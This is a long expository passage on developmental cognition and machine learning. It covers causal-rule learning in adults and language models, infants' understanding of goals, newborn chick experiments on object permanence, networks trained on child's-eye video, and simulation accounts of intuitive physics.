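Samiei and colleagues suspected that adults had done badly because they could only watch. They let 102 adults test any combination of four objects and stop when they liked. Another 102 each watched the tests that one of these explorers had run. Among the half of each group that faced an AND rule, 69% of explorers and 45% of watchers picked exactly the right objects, and 82% of explorers and 69% of watchers chose the right rule. Each watcher saw the same tests as an explorer, so the explorers presumably learned more because they ran each test to answer a question they already had in mind.

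Another group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of those facing an AND rule found the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the outcomes of the tests they choose, but the mismatched results may also have confused them. Either way, adults can learn AND rules. The experiment included no children, so it did not test whether children who explore would still do better than adults who explore.

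Samiei and colleagues also ran six language models on the task, with 24 trials for each rule. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 AND trials and all 24 OR trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model succeeded in 8 AND trials and all 24 OR trials, and its chat model in 1 and 11. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models did worse on AND rules than the top human explorers, but those people were chosen for their perfect scores. GPT-5 did better on AND rules than the explorers as a whole (92% against 67%), and its successful runs used slightly fewer tests (10.4 against 11.2). The weaker models had the same trouble with AND rules as adults, perhaps because the models were trained on text written by adults.

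In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave similar machines to agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and told them the rule would be AND or OR. The agents solved every standard problem. The researchers then made the task harder by changing the rule without warning after a few successes. In one version, the machine first needed A and B, and later C, D and E. Among the 30 runs in which the basic agent kept testing after the change, it found the new rule in 22 and named all five objects in the other eight.

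A harness, the software that feeds an AI model observations and carries out its actions, helped considerably. This one led the agent through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the evidence and checking the answer. With it, the agent found the new rule in 31 of 33 such runs. But the agent often answered too early to notice the change, until the researchers added a monitor that warned it when a rule seemed to have stopped working. The researchers had therefore built in the assumption that rules can change. Even with the monitor, the agent solved only 30% of problems in which the order of the objects mattered, compared with 20% for the basic agent.

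These results are still a large advance. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reported that Google's language model LaMDA did worse on causal reasoning, including blicket tasks, than on anything else. It suggested that children may learn such things only by exploring, and that language alone may not be enough. The 2026 agents explored, but they learned how to in training, much of it on text. So a machine can find the blickets without engineers writing a theory of causes into it. It can learn general assumptions about causes beforehand and work out the particular rule during the task.

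### Reaches, detours and effort

Other people are among the most important causes in an infant's life, and they act for reasons. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys, so that the hand could either follow its old path to the other toy or take a new path to the old one. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand followed the familiar path to the other toy. They did not do this when an inanimate object made similar movements. They seem to have understood the hand's reach in terms of its goal.

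In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times. Infants who had first watched the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way did not look longer at the jump.

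Both results follow from the rule that an agent takes the easiest available path to what it values. If V is the value of a goal and C the effort of reaching it, the agent chooses the goal and path that make V − C as large as possible, and stays put if V − C is negative for every option. An observer who knows the goal can use the rule to predict the path, and one who sees the path can infer the goal by asking which one would make that path the easiest. For example, jumping over a wall makes sense if the jumper wants the ball behind it. If there is no wall, jumping makes sense only if the jumper has another goal, such as exercise.

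The effort an agent is willing to make also shows how much it values its goal. Suppose someone will climb a wall to get a ball if the climb takes 3 units of effort, but not if it takes 5. To get a cube, the same person will make a climb that takes 5 units, but not one that takes 7. The ball must be worth between 3 and 5 units of effort to this person and the cube between 5 and 7, so the person should choose the cube if neither takes any effort to get.

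In 2017, Shari Liu, Tomer Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke tested whether infants use the effort an agent makes to reach a goal to judge how much it values that goal. Ten-month-olds watched a cartoon character jump higher walls for one target than for another, and then saw it choose between the two. The infants looked longer when it chose the target for which it had made less effort. In another 2017 study, Liu and Spelke found that six-month-olds expect an agent to take the least curved path that the obstacles allow, so their idea of efficiency goes beyond a preference for straight lines.

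It is less clear that infants use goals to predict actions. A 2012 experiment suggested that after two objects swap places, 11-month-olds expect a hand to reach for the same object as before, and look there before the hand arrives. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), a replication by several laboratories, reported that infants anticipated the hand's old path rather than its goal. As with the children who could not find the fallen ball, noticing afterwards that something was odd may be easier than predicting what will happen.

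### Before they can reach

Six-month-olds may have learned about goals by reaching for things themselves, and earlier experiments seemed to support this. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up, showed no understanding of other people's reaches until they had spent a few minutes wearing Velcro mittens that stuck to soft toys. But their learning was oddly uneven. They attributed goals only to a person who wore the same mittens and touched the same toys, yet they became sensitive to needless detours after training that included no barriers.

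Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, suspected that the infants already understood something about agents and that picking things up was a confusing example, because a viewer can't see how a hand grips a ball from above. They tested 152 three-month-olds without mittens. Each infant first watched films of a woman reaching for a ball, usually over a barrier. Then the barrier was removed, and the woman reached either along the same curved path or straight to the ball.

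When the woman wore a glove and picked up the ball, infants looked about equally at the curved and straight reaches (18.0 and 16.8 seconds). When her hand was bare, they looked slightly longer at the curved reach (9.7 and 8.0 seconds). When she instead only touched the ball, which lit up and made a soft sound, infants looked clearly longer at the needlessly curved reach (15.4 and 12.4 seconds). Other infants, who had first seen the same reaches with the barrier behind the ball, where it was not in the way, looked slightly longer at the straight reach.

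In the next experiment, the hand stopped two centimetres short of the ball, which lit up half a second later. The preference disappeared, with infants looking at the curved reach for 15.3 seconds and the straight one for 16.4. Liu and colleagues repeated this comparison with 52 new infants. They registered their plan in advance and kept the testers unaware of which films each infant saw. When the hand touched the ball, infants looked at the curved reach for 12.2 seconds and the straight one for 7.8. When it stopped short, they looked for 11.4 and 12.9 seconds respectively.

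A gap and a delay spoil the impression of launching, so at three months infants seem to care about efficiency mainly when they can see that an action has an effect. A preference for familiar sights does not explain this, because the curved path was equally familiar in every group. But Liu and colleagues point out that the infants may not have expected efficient action, and may only have noticed that an obstacle relevant to the reach was gone.

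The experiments also count against the idea that infants must first reach for things successfully themselves. They do not rule out learning by watching, and no one has shown that a newborn treats people as causes.

### Helpers and hinderers

Spelke holds that infants do not combine the agent system with the social system until they are about ten months old. Before then, they can see that someone wants to climb a hill, and that two people are engaging with each other, but not that one person wants another to succeed. She thinks language brings about the change, once infants understand that people speak to someone about something.

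Kiley Hamlin disagrees with Spelke. In her reply, *Core morality?* (2023), she argues that experiments show infants have a robust understanding of social goals well before ten months. In one such experiment, from 2007, Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet that tried to climb a steep hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Both six- and ten-month-olds then tended to reach for the character that had helped.

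Critics thought that the infants might like whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against a social cue and concluded that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. A more serious problem is that other laboratories have struggled to reproduce the preference for helpers. In the original study of one version, in which a puppet tries to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate this result and failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment following detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the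 helper.

The largest attempt was ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories followed a single preregistered plan to measure precisely the size of infants' preference for helpers over hinderers (*Infants social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*). It found no reliable preference for helpers. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, say they cannot tell whether the preference does not exist, the method failed to bring it out, or something else interfered, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

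More recently, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported a successful replication. It used a story about a ball instead of a hill, and recorded where infants looked rather than which character they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, since an infant who reaches makes only one choice. But Spelke's account also allows that 11-month-olds are old enough to understand helping, so the result does not decide between Spelke and Hamlin.

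ManyBabies 4 is consistent with Spelke's claim about younger infants but gives it little support, because an infant might understand helping and still not prefer helpers. It does undermine the best-known evidence for Hamlin's view. The evidence about reaches and detours does not depend on infants liking anyone, so it has to be judged separately.

### The same tests for machines

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) adapted experiments like Woodward's and Gergely's to test machines. An AI system watches simple animations of an agent moving around a grid, followed by an expected and an unexpected ending. It passes if its prediction error is larger for the unexpected ending. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), the system should predict that agents pursue objects rather than places, have their own preferences, respect solid barriers and take efficient paths.

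Gala Stojnić, Lake and colleagues later showed the animations to 11-month-olds. The infants expected agents to pursue objects and to move efficiently. The study also tested neural networks trained on the benchmark's own training animations, but they did not capture what the infants knew. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead describes a program that starts with priors about agents' goals and how efficiently they pursue them, and uses a few examples to work out what a particular agent wants.

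The Bayesian program shows that a built-in rule, something like "agents take the path of least effort", is enough for most of these tasks. The networks' failure is weaker evidence that the rule has to be built in, because the networks had seen only simple animations of shapes on a grid, while the infants had spent 11 months among people.

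## Newborn chicks, child's-eye video and machines given the same experience

To separate what human infants have learned from what they were born with, researchers would have to control everything the infants see from birth. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge: Insights from Precocial Species*, explain that nobody can do this because it would be wrong to deprive a baby of light or company, and newborns can do so little that few tests would work. Rodents are poor substitutes because rearing them in the dark disrupts the development of their visual cortex.

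Domestic chicks are much better suited to such experiments. They can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, and they imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous thing they meet and following it. This is normally the mother hen, but a ball or an animation also works. If the thing disappears, the chick tries to rejoin it, which shows researchers where the chick expects it to be. This is more demanding than a looking-time test because the chick has to act on its expectation, which two-year-olds failed to do when they searched for a fallen ball.

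### Hiding a chick's companion

Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, raised each chick alone with a small object. They got the chick used to rejoining the object when it moved behind one of two identical screens. Then they made the object disappear and gave the chick a choice between two screens that differed in slant, height or width, so that only one could be hiding the object. The chicks consistently chose that screen.

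The result was the same when the experimenters kept chicks from touching or pecking the object beforehand. So chicks do not have to handle things to learn that a large object cannot fit behind a small screen. But these chicks had lived with the object and practised with screens, so they could still have learned something by watching.

According to the review *Thinking chickens*, chicks find it harder to work out where a ball has stopped from the direction it was moving before it disappeared. Infants have a similar gap, since they expect objects to follow unbroken paths at a younger age than they expect them to keep moving in the same direction.

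### A world where objects jump

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) controlled the chicks' experience much more strictly. They incubated the eggs in darkness and wore night-vision goggles to carry the chicks to their chambers. Each chamber was 66 centimetres long and 42 wide, with a display on each of two opposite walls, and contained no solid objects. They fed the chicks grain because a heap of grain does not keep its shape. Cameras tracked the chick, and a video-game engine started a trial whenever the chick approached the virtual object on which it had imprinted.

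In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a red object that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room. They never saw one object hide another. In the tests, which began on the fifth day, two screens rose from the virtual floor. In the easier trials, the object moved behind one of them. In the harder trials, a screen slid across to cover the object and then slid back, taking the object with it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen than near the other one in the easier trials, and seven did so in the harder trials.

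The chicks therefore expected a hidden object to persist without having seen anything disappear behind another object and reappear. This is stronger evidence of innateness than any looking-time study of four-month-olds can give, but it does not rule out all relevant experience. The chicks had watched a moving object for four days, and a chick that looks away and back will usually find the object still there. The results also average over hundreds of trials per chick, whereas Spelke's definition of innateness concerns the first effective encounters.

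The second experiment tested whether experience could overturn the expectation. Four chicks grew up in a natural world, where the object went behind one of two screens and was still there when the screens came down. Four others grew up in an unnatural world, where it always turned up behind the opposite screen. Both worlds were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of these events in four days. In the tests, the screens stayed up. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the screen the object had gone behind, including the four that had never seen it reappear there.

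The unnatural world resembles the grid on which the dot jumps, and the chicks behaved like a program with a fixed restriction rather than a soft bias that evidence could override. A machine that copied them faithfully would search well in the ordinary world but could not learn the rules of a game with teleporting objects.

Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching. They suggest that the embryo may learn it from retinal waves like those seen in fetal mice. The waves in mice have clear boundaries and move along unbroken paths, as objects do. A later critical period might make the expectation lasting. Spelke could call the expectation innate, since it would work the first time the chick encountered a hidden object. Moore and Lewkowicz could reply that the embryo had learned it.

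Experience after hatching still matters. Earlier work found that chicks developed impaired object permanence if they grew up with objects that visibly jumped from place to place. Hidden jumps had no effect. The samples were also small. The eight chicks in the second experiment completed about 1,660 trials each on average, which makes each chick's preference very clear, but four chicks per world are too few to show much about how chicks vary. At least one other finding about newly hatched chicks is in doubt. Justin Wood had reported that they spontaneously prefer slow-moving objects, but the later paper *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* did not find that preference.

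The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, accepts the results but suggests that they may have nothing to do with how chicks learn. An evolutionarily old part of the brain, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus, might continually estimate how likely it is that something worth approaching lies in each direction, and shift these estimates to follow any movement the chick sees. When the object slid behind a screen, the estimate would move there too. This could also explain success in the harder trials, since the estimate would move with the screen. On this account the expectation is innate but is not an inductive bias, because the circuit does not learn.

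A reader of Byrnes's post proposed an experiment that could help decide the matter. The chick's companion goes behind the first screen, then a different object comes out and goes behind the second. The chick might go to the second screen if its circuit merely follows movement, but should stay at the first if it keeps track of its companion as a separate object.

### Networks trained on a chick's view

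A chick that recognises an object after very little experience might need innate knowledge of objects to do so. One way to check is to give the same experience to a machine without that knowledge. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) did this in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, using an earlier experiment by Justin Wood. In that experiment, chicks spent their first week with a single virtual object that turned through only 60 degrees. In the second week, they had to choose between that object, seen from a new angle, and an unfamiliar one. They did well from all 11 new angles, even though changing the angle could alter the image more than changing the object.

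Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a simulated chick around it and recorded 80,000 images from its viewpoint. They used these images to train vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. The networks had no built-in description of objects or space. Training mainly taught them to give similar internal descriptions to images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other, and different descriptions to the rest.

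Almost all the networks matched or beat the chicks. But the chicks got no labels, whereas to get an answer from a network, the researchers had to add a simple classifier and train it on labelled pictures of both objects. In the main test, they trained the classifier on 11 of the 12 ranges of angles and tested it on the remaining one. The networks still performed about as well as the chicks when the classifier was trained on only one range. With a method that used no labels, a network scored above chance.

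The chick's and the network's data are hard to compare. The network had 80,000 images, or about 2.2 hours of video at ten images a second, while the chick spent a week in the chamber. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an animal takes in about 430,000 images a day if it sleeps half the time and learns from a new image every tenth of a second. That comes to about three million in a week, so the network had less than 3% as many different images. But it went through them 100 times, which gave it eight million opportunities to learn.

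This result weakens the case for innate knowledge in object recognition, since a fairly general learner performed the same task after training on similar data. However, the learner's training rule included the assumption that successive views belong together. This assumption resembles the continuity principle but is weaker, and it is especially helpful in a room with only one object. Convolutional networks, whose wiring reflects the spatial layout of images, did 7.3% better than the transformers with the same training rule.

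Chicks also need the right kind of experience to recognise objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Pandey, Wood and Wood used line drawings in *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* to compare the failures of chicks and networks as well as their successes. Comparing both is a better test of whether they learn alike than comparing successes alone, because many different learners might succeed at the same task.

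Other machines did much worse in copies of the chicks' chambers. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) used agents that moved around and learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards they generated themselves (intrinsic motivation). Only some of the agents imprinted, and the agents recognised objects much less well than the chicks did. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, chicks recognised an object against new backgrounds, but every artificial agent failed because it had learned the object and its background together.

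The transformers' success shows that these agents' results are not enough to conclude that a newborn needs innate knowledge of objects, at least for recognizing them from new angles. But it does not fully close the gap between machines and chicks, because researchers chose the transformers' images, while a chick has to decide for itself where to go and what to look at.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, propose that visual development is a blind process of fitting, like evolution, in which the visual system gradually adapts to whatever patterns the newborn encounters. The chicks in the unnatural world are hard to reconcile with this view, because they had four days of perfectly regular data about hidden objects and did not adapt to it. A general learner with enough memory would probably learn that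 the object always reappears on the other side, which would make it a poor model of a chick. Wood and colleagues suggest training networks first on simulated retinal waves, and then limiting how much later experience can change them.

### Words from one child's head camera

Researchers cannot control what a child sees, but they can record some of it. The SAYCam dataset contains video from head cameras that three young children wore for about two hours a week. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) puts the total at 478 hours, recorded when the children were roughly six to 32 months old. One child, known as S, contributed 194 hours, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025).

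Orhan, Gupta and Lake used these recordings in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) to ask how much of children's early knowledge a generic learner could acquire. They thought the full question was out of reach, so they studied only visual categories. Their networks learned useful high-level descriptions of images without labels. Orhan and Lake extended this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023). Lake had previously proposed giving machines start-up software, and these studies helped to show how much a machine could learn without it.

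Lake also worked on the best-known study of this kind. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of recordings from one child, made when the child was between six and 25 months old. One part of the network processed still frames and another processed transcripts of speech. Training moved the network's representations of a frame and the words spoken with it closer together, and moved those of mismatched frames and words further apart. The word "ball" occurs with many different scenes, but balls are more common in those scenes than in others, so the network can gradually connect the word with the object.

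The network learned many of the links between words and things in the child's daily life, with no built-in concept of an object. It generalised less well. Anna Mao notes in an account for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics that it had trouble naming objects in unfamiliar scenes. A network can also match names to pictures without representing that a ball is solid or that it still exists under a blanket.

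At ten waking hours a day, the child would have been awake for about 5,800 hours over those 19 months, so the network received roughly 1% of the child's experience. But Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* that such networks go through shuffled recordings hundreds of times. A hundred passes would amount to 6,100 hours, slightly more than the child's waking hours in that period. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a network in a single pass, in the order the child experienced the events, although it stored and replayed some earlier material. It performed worse than a network trained in the usual way, but came much closer to it than other single-pass methods did.

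Two further studies tested how much the result depends on the data and the learner. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcription to obtain about seven times as much data, from all three children. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, gave a network a bias towards finding and tracking objects before connecting them with words. This helps because the thing a parent names is often out of view or surrounded by clutter. The bias raised accuracy on a naming test by 2.6 percentage points over the network of Vong and colleagues. It therefore helped the network learn words from a child's video, but most of the learning did not depend on it.

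Head-camera video also reflects what the child already knows. A toddler who understands objects turns towards them, picks them up and looks at them from several sides, and a network trained on the video benefits from these actions. The network's success therefore does not show that a learner without such knowledge could have collected equally good data.

### Objects from 132 hours of video

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to innate object knowledge. Its network receives one complete video frame and about a tenth of another, taken a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest. The complete frame shows what things look like, and the visible patches of the later frame show how they have moved. To predict the missing parts, the network has to learn which parts of a scene move together.

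Aw and colleagues can then find an object by altering the input so that one small patch, such as part of a cup, appears to have moved. They check what else moves in the network's prediction. If the network has learned well, the rest of the cup moves and the table does not. They treat the pixels that move together as one object.

One version learned from 868 hours of child's-eye video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. Another learned from 132 hours from one child between nine and 30 months, or about 13 waking days. Both estimated depth and picked out objects well without labelled examples, and performance remained good when the network was trained on the single child's recordings only once, in order of age. The network trained on all 34 children also scored close to 100% on most parts of a test in which a hand moved one or two objects. That test was fairly easy, because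 the network was given the hand's final position and only had to do better than a prediction of no change.

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". They built in the network's structure, its way of learning and the procedures for extracting answers, and let it learn the content from experience. They see this as a challenge to theories that infants have extensive innate concepts. But the procedure for finding objects already defines an object as whatever moves as a unit, which is close to Spelke's cohesion principle. The network therefore learned which things in a scene fit a definition the researchers had supplied.

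Performance fell substantially when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames instead of showing one in full. V-JEPA 2, another general video model, did well on the hand test after its usual training but not after training on the children's video. A researcher who had tried only that model might have concluded that the recordings contained too little information to learn from.

The test left out object permanence, which is the expectation the chicks give the best evidence for being innate. The network compares two frames less than half a second apart, so it has no memory of a toy that disappeared behind a screen a minute ago. Aw and colleagues plan to give later versions a longer memory, which would let them test whether a child's video is enough to learn that hidden objects still exist.

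## Judging block towers: the mental simulation account

Adults can usually tell at a glance whether a stack of dishes will fall over. This takes more than knowing that objects are solid and lasting, because the answer depends on where each dish is, how heavy it is and what supports it. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people make such judgments by running quick mental simulations, like those of a video game's physics engine, and called this process the intuitive physics engine. It is a theory of human thought, but some researchers also use it to argue about how to build AI.

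### Running the scene forwards

The engine is an object-based causal model. It first represents the scene as separate three-dimensional objects, each with a position, a shape and a mass, along with the forces acting on them. It then applies rough physical rules to work out how the objects will be arranged a short time later, and repeats this step from each new arrangement.

A game engine produces one future from one starting point. People are never sure exactly where things are, so the proposed mental engine runs several simulations from slightly different starting points and combines the results. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, write a single step as

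sₜ₊₁ ~ Φ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the scene at time t, Φ is the engine, and the sign ~ means that the next state is a random draw from a range of possible ones. With N simulations that start from the states s₁ to s_N, the judgment is an average:

J = [Q(Φ\*(s₁)) + … + Q(Φ\*(s_N))] / N

Here Φ\* means applying the engine repeatedly until the simulation ends, and Q is whatever the person wants to know. For "Will it fall?", Q is the proportion of blocks that fell. To judge which way the tower will fall, a person can look at where the blocks ended up in the same simulations.

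Battaglia and colleagues' model has three adjustable parameters. Sigma (σ) is the observer's uncertainty about where each block is, phi (ϕ) is the size of unseen forces the observer might expect, such as a draught or a knock, and mu (μ) is how much heavier some blocks are than others.

### A stable block that looks unsafe

Suppose a block of width 1 rests on another, with its centre 0.4 to the right of the lower block's centre. It is stable, because it topples only if this offset exceeds 0.5. If perceptual noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the simulations leave out unseen forces, each simulation draws its starting offset from a normal distribution centred on 0.4. The tipping point is 0.1, or half a standard deviation, above the mean, so the block falls in about 31% of simulations.

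| True offset | What the block does | Share of simulations in which it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Stands | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | Stands | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | Stands | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | Falls | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | Falls | 0.93 |

Without noise, the last column would jump from 0 to 1 at the tipping point. Because the model includes noise, it predicts that people will be confident about blocks far from that point and less sure about blocks closer to it, and that they will make mistakes in both directions.

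How often someone gets a yes-or-no question wrong also depends on how many simulations they run. A person who relies on one simulation has a 31% chance of wrongly expecting the block at 0.4 to fall. Going with the majority of five lowers that to about 17%, and with a great many simulations the error disappears.

Running more simulations does not always help with taller towers. Ten blocks have nine joints between them. If each joint held in 69% of simulations, independently of the others, the whole tower would stand in only 0.69⁹ of them, or about 4%. (Real joints aren't independent, because each block's position affects the joints above and below it.) The model would predict with near certainty that a stable tower was about to collapse. Battaglia and colleagues included a delicately balanced tower of this kind in their experiments, and people rated it among the least stable they saw, an illusion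 that also makes balanced stones so striking.

### Towers and a bumped table

In the first experiment, 13 people saw each of 60 ten-block towers six times and rated whether it would fall on a scale from 1 to 7. The model fitted their average ratings best when σ was 0.2, a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side, and ϕ was equivalent to a light tap. Battaglia and colleagues kept σ at 0.2 for the other four experiments. They also compared the model with versions that omitted parts of it.

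| Judgment | Correlation with people, full model | Correlation with people, reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no uncertainty) |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no uncertainty) |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are heavier? | 0.80 | 0.63 (ignores weight) |
| Which way, if some blocks are heavier? | 0.78 | 0.41 (ignores weight) |
| Which colour of block falls off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles) |
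| The same, with the direction of the bump shown | 0.86 | 0.64 (ignores obstacles) |

People's yes-or-no answers about the towers were right only 66% of the time, and the noisy model predicted their ratings much better than the correct answers from exact physics did. Feedback cannot explain this, because the ratings did not improve with practice, and ten other people who got no feedback gave almost the same ratings.

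In the hardest test, people saw red and yellow blocks in various piles on a table, sometimes with barriers along its edges, and judged which colour was more likely to end up on the floor if the table was bumped. The model matched their judgments clearly less well when it ignored the barriers. Ignoring the direction of the bump lowered the correlation only from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be chance, so the evidence that people used the direction is weak.

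Battaglia and colleagues also tested whether people might use simple rules, such as "tall towers fall", instead of simulation. They tried combinations of features such as the number, height and position of the blocks. These predicted people's ratings less well than the simulation model in every experiment, even when all the towers were the same height, and the researchers had to fit them afresh for each task. However, the results rule out only the features they tried. The simulation model also had an advantage over any real observer, since it received the true positions of the blocks and did not have to find them in an image.

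A rival account based on memory does work in simpler situations. Smith and colleagues report that a model with no physics matches people's accuracy at judging which of two colliding objects is heavier. The model averages about 50 remembered collisions, weighted by their similarity to the present one. Smith and colleagues think memory cannot explain judgments about towers in this way, because blocks can be stacked in too many ways.

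Evidence about how people reach their answers supports simulation more directly. In a 2017 experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, people watched one ball hit another and judged whether the first had caused the second to go into a goal. They looked where the second ball would have gone without the collision, while people who only had to report what had happened did not. People also take longer over a prediction when the model's simulations disagree, as if they were running more of them. The number of simulations is small in any case, about three to seven per judgment according to Battaglia and colleagues, and two to four in the later experiment on response times.

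### Wrong beliefs about motion

People's false beliefs about simple motion are evidence against the idea that they have a fairly accurate physics engine in their heads. Michael McCloskey and colleagues found in the early 1980s that many people think a ball leaving a curved tube will keep curving, when it actually goes straight. Many also think an object dropped by someone walking will fall straight down, although it keeps moving forwards as it falls.

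Battaglia and colleagues point out that most people in those studies typically gave the right answer. Smith and colleagues add that the studies used abstract diagrams or asked people to explain principles, which may call on a different mental system from the one people use to catch a ball. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, also argue that whether someone's physics looks accurate or faulty depends on the task. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. The engine now accounts only for what people expect to see when a realistic scene unfolds, not for everything they believe about motion.

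### Conclusions that need no simulation

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2016 that simulation can explain only a limited part of physical reasoning. Engineers' simulations, whether of helicopters or colliding galaxies, start with a detailed description, and people often reason without one. For example, anyone can tell that marbles in a sealed box will still be there after a bumpy car journey, without knowing how many marbles there are, what shape the box is or which way the car turned. A simulation would have to fill in all these details, and would show only that the marbles stayed inside in that one case. The rule that solid things do not pass through closed walls gives the answer at once. This rule is much closer to the principles that Spelke attributes to infants than to a physics engine.

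Supporters of simulation can accept that people also use rules. Smith and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged how turning one gear in a chain would affect another. People took longer when the gears were further apart, as if they were working through the chain one gear at a time, until they discovered a rule that let them skip the intermediate steps. Battaglia and colleagues also found signs that people use rules of thumb when a simulation would take too long or require too much precision. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* reports experiments that support a specialised mental system for physics, but notes that sufficiently general rules might perform the same function without any simulation.

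### When two events seem likelier than one

Davis also conceived a set of experiments that test a firm prediction of the simulation account. In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues showed 60 people short clips in which a pink sphere dropped towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew across its path. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. People estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. Later they saw the same scene and estimated the chance that both the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would end up on the grass.

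The combined event cannot be more likely than the sphere landing on the grass, because the sphere lands on the grass whenever the combined event happens. Yet people's average probability estimates were 45% for the combined event and 37% for the sphere landing on the grass at all. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Counting simulations should never lead a person to judge two events together more likely than one of them alone. If the ball hits the sphere and the sphere lands on the grass in three simulations out of ten, the sphere lands on the grass in at least three. A person who ran a few new simulations for each question might get the order wrong by chance, but these errors would go both ways and cancel out over many people.

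Ludwin-Peery and colleagues then checked whether people had misread the question. They tried three wordings on another 180 people, including one with the phrase "that both will happen", and the gap was still about seven percentage points. They found a gap again when they asked 100 other people about block towers containing a red block that might be heavy or light. People put the chance that a tower would stay up at 40%, but the chance that the red block was heavy and the tower would stay up at 45%.

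Bass and colleagues (2022) suggest that people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant. If the question is only about the sphere, they may leave out the cannonball, and the simulated sphere drops into the hole. If the question mentions the cannonball, they include it, and the sphere sometimes gets knocked onto the grass. The two answers come from different simulations, so they can be inconsistent. According to Smith and colleagues, this model predicts the size of the error in a range of scenes.

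This explanation fits the cannonball well, but its application to the towers is less obvious, because nobody can leave out a block that is holding up others. People might instead assume that the red block is light until someone suggests otherwise. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* also found that some physical set-ups do not produce the fallacy at all, and a good explanation would have to predict this.

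Other shortcuts have more independent support. Game engines often calculate collisions using a simple box or hull around an object and use the detailed shape only to draw it. *Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2017) explores the idea that the mind uses similar tricks. If infants track objects as rough bodies, this could explain why ten-month-olds who saw a duck and a shoe did not conclude that there were two objects.

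A simulation theory with enough shortcuts can fit any result. In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues argue that any viable simulation theory must keep three core commitments, and that spelling these out makes the theory less plausible. At the least, its supporters need to say in advance when people will simulate, what they will leave out of the simulation and when they will use a rule instead. The model of Bass and colleagues does some of this for one kind of error, but no general account exists yet.

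### A network that learned from 180,000 towers

The tower experiments tested adults, who had handled objects all their lives, so they provide little evidence about where the engine comes from. Smith and colleagues suggest that a learner might start by assuming only that the world contains objects with properties and that laws govern how they move, then learn the particular laws from experience. A more radical alternative is to learn to judge towers from pictures, without any description of objects or forces.

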